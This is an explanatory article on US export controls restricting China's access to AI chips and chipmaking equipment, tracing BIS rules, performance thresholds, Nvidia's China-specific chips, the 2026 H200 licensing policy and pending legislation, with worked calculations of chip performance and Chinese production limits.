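# Export controls on AI chips, quantum and biotechnology components, and the separation of Chinese and American technology

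## How export controls work and why they reached AI chips in 2022

Export controls are rules that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who may receive them. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. AI chips are processors built for the large matrix calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States has since added controls on some quantum computing components and biotechnology instruments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

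Export controls can delay the target country's technology or cause it to develop separately. A delayed country follows the same technical path as before but reaches each point later, as when a Chinese developer gets its Nvidia chips two years late. A country develops separately when it adopts different components, software or methods and would keep them even if the controls ended. For example, a Chinese developer might rewrite its software for Huawei's chips and stay with them once Nvidia's are on sale again.

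### What goes into an AI chip

AI developers want chips because they need compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. A model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it works through a large body of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip when the controls began, has a peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, of which a developer might sustain 40%. At that rate, one chip would need about 150 years, while two thousand would need about four weeks, provided they can exchange results fast enough to work as one machine. A developer with fewer or slower chips can wait longer, train a smaller model,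 or look for methods that need less calculation. Running a finished model also takes compute, and the amount grows with the number of users.

Making such a chip involves companies in several countries. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design chips but own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced designs, the foundry has usually been TSMC in Taiwan. China's largest foundry is SMIC.

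A foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can draw much narrower lines and so produce faster chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. In January 2020, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, only a few companies could manufacture the most sophisticated chips, including Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

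High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and consists of stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. In 2022 nearly all HBM came from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Programmers use the hardware through a layer of software, CUDA for Nvidia's chips and CANN for Huawei's Ascend chips, and moving a program from one to the other takes work. Engineers call all the layers together, from chipmaking machines through chips and software to AI models, a technology stack.

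Few of these chips are made in American factories, but the United States still has leverage over the supply chain because advanced foundries everywhere use American manufacturing equipment and chip designers use American design software.

### One sale, from seller to buyer

Suppose that in November 2022 an American company wants to sell a thousand of its best AI chips, stored in a California warehouse, to a cloud-computing firm in Shanghai. The sale is subject to the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had amended a month earlier through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The seller has to find out whether it needs an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use.

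The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first classifies controlled items, giving each kind a number on its Commerce Control List. The October 2022 rule created number 3A090 for chips above certain performance limits and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them, so sellers cannot avoid the controls by shipping the chips inside a server.

The need for a licence also depends on the destination. Every entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason applies to particular countries. The main reason for 3A090 was "regional stability", which in 2022 applied to China. The seller would not have needed a licence for that reason to send the same chips to a buyer in Germany. The licence requirement also covers re-exports from a third country and transfers inside China, so the Shanghai firm could not lawfully pass the chips on to another firm in China without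 permission.

The seller must also check whether the end user is on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that cannot be sent controlled items without a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organisations by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. For many listed organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the Regulations, including ordinary goods that would otherwise need no licence.

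A sale can require a licence because of its end use, even if the buyer is on no list. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its goods will go into a Chinese supercomputer or a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. If a reseller cannot name the final user, BIS advises the seller to get a written statement that the reseller understands the rules. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain sales need a licence because the risk of diversion is too high.

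The Shanghai sale fails at the second check, so the company must apply for a license. In October 2022 BIS set a "presumption of denial" for most such applications, which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. Few exceptions were available to the company. One covers repairs and software updates for equipment that had reached China lawfully.

If TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and ships them straight to Shanghai, the sale still needs a US licence, just as the sale from California did, even though the chips never enter the United States. US rules had long covered some foreign goods through a content test: a high-tech product bound for China could need a licence if American parts made up more than 25% of its value. A chip from a Taiwanese foundry may contain no American parts, but the foreign direct product rule can still cover it because that rule depends on how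 a product was made. Under the version that BIS wrote for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip falls under US law if it meets three conditions: it exceeds the performance limits; it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product; and someone in the transaction knows that it is going to China, or into a device that is. TSMC's chips in this example meet all three conditions.

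### The 2018 Act and the first list

The legal authority for these controls dates from August 2018, when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were worried about technologies too new to appear on any control list. Section 1758 of the Act, codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, directs the President to run a continuing process to identify technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. They must also invite public comment. Once they have identified a technology, Commerce must require a licence for exports to, at a minimum, countries under a US embargo, including arms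 embargoes such as the one on China.

Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first attempt at a list, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). BIS set out fourteen categories and asked the public which technologies within them deserved control. The first category was biotechnology, with synthetic biology and genetic engineering among the examples. The second was artificial intelligence, with eleven examples, including neural networks and "AI chipsets". Quantum computing, quantum encryption and quantum sensing formed another category, and "stacked memory on chip" appeared under microprocessors.

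The list was a request for comments and imposed no controls. Some of its categories, such as natural language processing and 3D printing, were so broad that nobody could have licensed every export in them. But it shows that officials were already looking at AI chips, quantum technology and biotechnology four years before the October 2022 rule. BIS chose not to issue that rule under section 1758, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions, and took comments after the rule was in force. By not using section 1758, the agency also stayed outside the process in which Congress had told officials to weigh whether a control would work.

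### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

The measures against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) its method for reaching chips made abroad. On 16 May 2019, BIS put the company and 68 affiliates on the Entity List. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) rested mainly on a federal indictment accusing Huawei of causing goods, technology and banking services to go from the United States to Iran without a licence. Anyone sending Huawei an item under US jurisdiction now needed a licence, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of refusal. It added another 46 affiliates in August.

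Huawei could get around US export controls by having its chip-design arm, HiSilicon, design chips and a foreign foundry make them. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains that this was lawful because foreign manufacturers could make most products with American equipment and technology, and sell them, without coming under those controls.

BIS closed that route in May 2020 by widening the foreign direct product rule. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, a foreign foundry now needed a licence to deliver chips to Huawei if it made them to Huawei's design with certain American equipment. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production. In the same announcement, less than a year after the listing, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei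 had responded by stepping up "an indigenization effort" to replace US technology, though the effort still depended on that technology.

The May rule covered chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy chips designed by foreign companies. On 17 August 2020 the Commerce Department (2020) announced an amendment that ended this. The amended rule depended on whether a listed Huawei company was the buyer, intermediary or final user of the foreign-made item, or would build it into its own equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 38 more Huawei affiliates at the same time, many of them cloud-computing units. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also ended a temporary licence that had let companies keep supporting existing Huawei equipment, and kept only a narrow permission for security research. Trade associations had warned that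 phones without software updates would become a security risk, and BIS accepted that part of their case.

### The EUV machine that did not ship

American officials tried to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to a Chinese customer well before BIS extended its rules to foreign foundries in May 2020. The Dutch government had licensed the sale of the $150 million machine in 2018, and press reports identified the customer as SMIC. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether it met the 25% content test. A Reuters source said that it did not, which left Washington with no legal way to block the sale.

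American officials turned to persuasion and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, during a visit in June 2019. Rutte received an intelligence report at the White House on 18 July on what might follow if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The company was still waiting for an answer to a new application in January 2020.

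China kept receiving the older DUV machines, and ASML expected its Chinese sales to rise in 2020. The episode therefore left Chinese foundries without one decisive tool, but they kept buying most of the others.

### The letters of August 2022

Until the summer of 2022, a Chinese company outside the Entity List could buy the best AI chips. On 26 August the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. According to the company's filing to investors, reproduced in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022), the requirement also covered complete systems built around those chips. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that it would also apply to any later Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance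 and the speed of its connections to other chips.

This was an "is informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) traced it to section 744.21 of the Regulations, which allows such letters where goods might reach a military user, and noted that BIS rarely sends them. A letter binds only the company that receives it and needs no published rule. AMD also received one. McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* that AMD had to stop selling its MI250 to China but could still sell the less powerful MI100. Nvidia warned that it might lose up to $400 million in sales, while AMD expected no material effect.

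### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, publicly explained the reasoning. Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Under that approach, a control could loosen as the frontier moved on. He said the approach was out of date and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

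He also named the fields that mattered most. The first was computing, including microelectronics, quantum information systems and artificial intelligence, followed by biotechnology and clean energy. He called for the largest possible lead in chips, however, while most of what he said about biotechnology and clean energy concerned investment at home.

In another passage, Sullivan drew on the sanctions against Russia earlier that year to argue that export controls could be more than preventive. They could "impose costs on adversaries" and even wear down their forces over time. Both passages describe a policy of delay. One country can lead another only if both are following the same technological path, and Sullivan did not address the possibility that China might take a different one.

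### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS published its general rule on 7 October and brought it into force in stages over the next two weeks. The rule extended a requirement that BIS had privately imposed on Nvidia and AMD to every seller, and it added controls on supercomputers, chipmaking and the work of Americans in the Chinese chip industry.

| Part of the rule | What needs a licence | Extra applications BIS expected each year |
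|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips above the performance limits, and computers containing them, sent to or within China | 1,600 |
| Supercomputers | Specified items that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China | 5 |
| Chipmaking machines | Specified advanced machines sent to China | 50 |
| Chip factories and toolmakers | Items that the seller knows will help to make advanced chips, or certain chipmaking equipment, in China | 25 |
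| US persons | Shipping, arranging or servicing that helps advanced chipmaking in China, even with foreign goods | 5 |

The chip controls also required companies headquartered in China to get a licence before sending certain advanced chip designs out of the country if they had created them with American software. BIS justified the rule by saying that Chinese-designed chips had reached the military before. The requirement made it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries. Huawei had already lost access to those foundries in 2020, and the new rule restricted access for any Chinese company with a sufficiently powerful design.

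BIS defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). It also applied a new foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts based on American technology are made outside the United States, where ordinary controls would not cover them.

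Under the chipmaking controls, sellers needed a licence for listed machines, whoever the buyer was. They also needed one for almost anything else under the Regulations if they knew it would help a Chinese factory make chips beyond set technical thresholds. BIS treated factories in China owned by American or allied companies more leniently, promising to judge their applications case by case. Foreign companies that used China only to assemble or test chips for customers elsewhere could continue until April 2023 under a temporary licence.

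The part on "US persons" extended the controls to people's work as well as goods. Americans already needed permission to support foreign missile or nuclear programmes, but generally only if they knew that their work contributed to one. BIS now gave notice that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such support. An American engineer who serviced a Japanese machine in a Chinese chip factory could need a licence even if no American product was involved and he did not know what the chips were for.

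### Military purpose and the charge of containment

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the controls, but also cited human rights. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and to run autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said the same machines helped to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS added that AI surveillance tools let the authorities track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

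The document's firmest evidence concerned supercomputers. BIS had found in 2015 that the National University of Defense Technology used American processors in its Tianhe machines, and believed that those machines were used for work on nuclear explosives. The document contains much less evidence about commercial cloud companies or chatbot developers. To cover them, BIS relied on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. This policy made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", so BIS applied the licence requirement to the whole country.

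The day after the announcement, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold down Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. In December 2022, China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization, where it called the measures protectionism in the name of national security. The United States answered that the organization was not the place to judge national security matters.

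Statements by American officials give some support to the charge of economic containment. Sullivan presented leadership in computing as a source of economic growth as well as military strength, and seeking the largest possible lead in memory chips goes beyond keeping those chips out of missiles. BIS acknowledged that chipmaking equipment serves communications, health care and transport, but still wrote that China's ability to make advanced chips for itself would be contrary to American interests. The narrow range of products covered is evidence against the charge. Chinese companies could still buy chips below the limits, and foreign-owned factories in China could still apply for equipment with some chance of getting it. A policy meant only to make China poorer would probably have restricted much more trade.

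The most plausible reading is that the controls had a military purpose and that officials accepted, and in some cases welcomed, serious harm to civilian industry as a result. They did not believe they could tell a harmless Chinese buyer from a dangerous one, so they regulated chips by performance. This gave Nvidia a reason to design chips that fell just below the limit.

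## Which AI chips may be sold to China

BIS has changed its performance limits for AI chips several times since October 2022, and Nvidia has designed new chips to stay within them. As of December 2026, the best Nvidia chip that BIS will consider licensing for China is the H200, which went on sale in 2024 and is a generation behind the company's best. However, Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

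### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). Chips store numbers as strings of bits and calculate faster when the strings are shorter, often twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A limit on operations per second alone would therefore depend on which speed the seller quoted. TPP largely removes that problem by multiplying the speed by the bit length. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula as:

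TPP = 2 × MAC × b

MAC is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length. Each step counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers' published speeds already count both operations, so the TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Sellers must leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

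The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP. The table shows the TPP of the chips that matter most in this history. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it does so with its own memory.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) × bits | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
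|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

The H100, H800, H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. The B300 belongs to the next one, Blackwell.

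### The A800 and H800

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. (BIS introduced the name TPP later, but the calculation was the same.) Transfer speed matters because chips that train a model together have to wait for one another's results. The A100 was just over the TPP threshold and exactly at the transfer speed threshold.

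Nvidia responded by slowing the links between its chips. It sold China the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second, and then the H800, an H100 with links slowed from 900 to 400. It also removed most of the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers hardly use. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside these products as basically identical to the originals.

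A Chinese company could therefore buy an H800 without a licence, although its TPP was more than three times that of the A100, which the government had just stopped Nvidia from selling. The slow links made training less efficient, but programmers could recover some of the loss by having the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while calculating. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s.

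### Performance density and the H20

BIS closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence, and both the A800 and the H800 came under control.

It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have replaced one large chip with several small ones. Three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would together match an A100, though each would be far below 4,800. But if each measured 250 square millimetres, its density would be 6.8 and it would need a licence.

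| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | From 2,400 to just under 4,800 | From 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | From 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Under the lighter control, a seller could notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale could go ahead without a full licence application. A company can lower a chip's density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but the extra silicon is expensive.

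Nvidia did more or less that with the H20. It took the H100's processor, which measures 814 square millimetres, and switched off much of it. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. If Nvidia had fitted the same performance into half the area, the density would have been 5.8 and the chip would have come under the lighter control.

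To comply with BIS's export rules, Nvidia made the H20 85% slower at calculation than the H100, but gave up nothing else important to AI developers. The rules no longer covered the speed of links between chips, so the H20 has the H100's full 900 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia had reduced for the H800. The rules had never covered memory bandwidth for these chips, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

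### Why the H20 was still useful

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that a chip's computing speed matters most for training a model, while its memory bandwidth matters most for running one. A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes, and a chip must read all of it to generate each token for a single user. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can give one user at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for an H100. At two operations per parameter, the H20 needs about 8 trillion operations a second to do this. It can do 296 trillion at 8 bits, so most of the computing speed that Nvidia removed from the H100 would have been idle in this job.

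The comparison changes when a chip serves many people at once. The chip can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must do more arithmetic for each additional user. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its calculating speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at about 295. These figures leave out the memory that each user's conversation takes up, which also slows both chips. A busy chatbot company would therefore still prefer the H100, though the H20 is a much better chip for this work than its TPP suggests. The H20 is poor for training, where a developer would need nearly seven of them to match the peak speed of one H100.

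### The H20 needs a licence, then gets one

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The published limits had not covered these features. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

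Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August President Trump said that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales, and AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. The legal basis for this arrangement was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. By the end of August the government had not published a regulation to collect the money.

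The reversal brought Nvidia little business. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the company had left the H20 out of its forecast for the quarter, although it thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By November its sales of data-centre chips to China were essentially zero, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese regulators were by then also discouraging companies from buying the H20.

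### The H200 decision

Nvidia wanted to sell China a scaled-down version of its newer Blackwell chips. The administration decided against that in November 2025, but on 8 December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The offer also covered AMD's MI325X, and the government would take a 25% cut, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory, so it is good for both training and running models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". IFP, a Washington think tank, had argued the opposite just before the announcement, reasoning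 that Chinese factories could not make enough AI chips to meet demand, so each H200 would add to China's supply rather than replace a Huawei chip. It also expected Beijing to keep supporting Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington allowed to be sold.

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller still needs a licence. But officials now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes a second, only just fits. The B300 fails both tests. This was the first time that BIS had published a limit on the memory bandwidth of a complete AI chip, after the H20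 had shown why one was needed. (It already controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately.)

To get this treatment, the seller has to meet several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
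- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips have the stated performance.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China and six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in another country, BIS still reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial.

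The requirement to export from the United States also helps the government collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to ship it to China through the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the chips must enter the United States for testing before they go on to China, and that a presidential proclamation of 14 January put a 25% import tariff on them. The tariff works as an export fee but is legally a tax on imports, so it may avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

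CNAS, another Washington think tank, also calculated what the volume cap would allow. It estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, 85% of them (1.7 million) to American users. The cap would allow half that number, or 850,000, to be sold to China. AMD's chips brought the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If BIS also licensed older chips that fit under the new limits, such as the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

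CNAS doubted that BIS could enforce the conditions. Once chips are in China, one company can pass them to another. Chinese law also requires companies to help the military and security services, so a cloud provider such as Alibaba is unlikely to report a customer that Beijing wants to protect. The supply condition looks equally weak, because it is hard to see how Nvidia could truthfully certify that Chinese orders took nothing from American customers. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its advanced production was about three times what it could meet, and the H200 uses the same production lines as Blackwell chips. The laboratory test is easier to enforce, but it confirms only what the chip can do, and the main worry is who will use it.

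### Sales and legislation in late 2026

Few H200s reached China in the first half of the year. Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Licences were not the main obstacle. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences.

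The approved total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, which suggests that BIS had approved about as many chips as its rule allowed. The comparison is not exact, because CNAS converted AMD's chips into H200 equivalents.

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them, and its forecast included no further sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had been restricting imports of the H200. American policy has not changed. BIS can still license H200 sales, and it still refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default.

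Congress is close to writing part of that policy into law. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded it to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill. The politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping to divert Nvidia chips there, which the company denies. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, then described a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

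The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the bills for chip sales. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, had got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill by July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad. A third bill, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

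None of the three was law yet, but by 9 December all were in the House's final version of the defence bill and on course to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Overwatch Act would make little immediate difference to what Nvidia can sell, because BIS already refuses Blackwell licences by default. Its main effect would be to stop the President from offering Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation, as he offered the H200. The H200 could still go to China under licence unless Congress objected.

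### How far behind the permitted chips are

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the gap in theoretical chip performance between the United States and China under each version of the rules. They compared the TPP of the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, with that of the best chip Nvidia could export to China.

The gap would have been 3.54 times under the 2022 rule. Under the limits in force in 2025, with the H20 as the best exportable chip, it was 23.6 times. It fell back to 3.54 times once Trump allowed the H200. The first and last figures match because the 2022 rule let Nvidia keep the H100's full speed in the H800, and the H200 has the same processor as the H100. By this measure, the H200 decision reversed all the tightening that began in October 2023.

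The gap is smaller when measured per dollar. The B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. A Chinese buyer with a fixed budget could therefore get about twice as much computing power after the decision as before it. These calculations assume that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. They also treat the H20 and H200 as available, although each needed a licence and few Chinese companies were able to buy the H200.

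The figure of 3.54 also depends on the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips cannot process directly. IFP found that most leading developers were still using 8-bit arithmetic at the end of 2025, because shorter numbers cause more errors. The B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. If both chips work at 8 bits, its TPP is only about 2.4 times the H200's. That ratio will rise towards 3.54 as developers learn to train and run models with 4-bit numbers.

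TPP is also a peak figure, which a chip reaches only when data arrives in time. It leaves out the amount and speed of memory and the speed of the links. It also leaves out software, which may matter more than any of these in comparisons with Chinese chips. The H200 calculates about 32% faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but IFP judged the real difference to be larger because Huawei's software malfunctions more often, especially when many chips work together.

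Developers can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them. IFP calculated that a Chinese laboratory could build a training system from H200s for about 50% more than an equally powerful American system built from B300s. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. Apart from the January 2026 volume cap, BIS's limits apply to individual chips, so they affect what a Chinese developer pays for a given amount of compute more than how much it can assemble.

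## Chipmaking machines and memory: the limits on what China can produce

Each AI chip that reaches China adds a fixed amount of compute, and its value falls as better chips come out. A chipmaking machine adds to the supply for as long as it runs, often more than ten years. One of ASML's faster DUV machines can expose about 250 silicon wafers an hour. If it runs 80% of the time, it makes about 1.75 million exposures a year. An advanced wafer might need 40 of them, so this one machine could do the lithography for about 44,000 wafers, enough for more than a million large AI processors. (A real factory divides the work among several machines and needs hundreds of others for the remaining steps.)

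Controls on machines take longer to work than controls on chips, because factories can keep using the equipment they already have. But their effect grows each year, as TSMC and its rivals install better machines and SMIC cannot. The value of the chip controls also depends on the machine controls, because if China could make equivalent chips in quantity, refusing to sell it Nvidia's would mainly create customers for Huawei.

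### From a wafer to a finished chip

A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine shines a pattern onto it through a mask. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath or deposit new material on top. The foundry repeats this for dozens of layers, over roughly three months, and cuts the wafer into dies, small rectangles that each carry one copy of the circuit.

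Some dies do not work. The share that do is called the yield, and it falls quickly as dies get larger, because a single flaw can ruin a whole die. A simple model is:

Y = e^(−A × d)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and d is the number of flaws per square centimetre. With 0.12 flaws per square centimetre, the yield is 87% for a phone processor of 1.2 square centimetres and 45% for an AI die of 6.65 square centimetres, about the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Designers can make some flawed dies usable by switching off the damaged part.

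The last stage is packaging, in which a company mounts the working dies and the HBM on a base with very fine wiring. A mistake here wastes the memory as well as the processors. An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so the number of finished chips is:

N = p × the smaller of (W × D × Y ÷ 2) and (H ÷ 8)

W is the number of wafers, D the number of dies on each, H the number of HBM stacks and p the share of chips that survive packaging. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size. The table assumes 40,000 wafers a year and a packaging yield of 90%.

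| Die yield | HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2 million | 720,000 | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| 60% | 2 million | 960,000 | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| 45% | 6 million | 720,000 | 750,000 | 648,000 |
| 60% | 6 million | 960,000 | 750,000 | 675,000 |

Memory limits output when only two million memory stacks are available, so a better die yield would not increase it. Tripling the number of stacks would almost triple output, and the supply of dies would then become the limit.

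The top row is invented but close to one estimate of Huawei's position in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. At two dies each, 1.5 million dies would make 750,000 chips. Other estimates of output were similar. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000.

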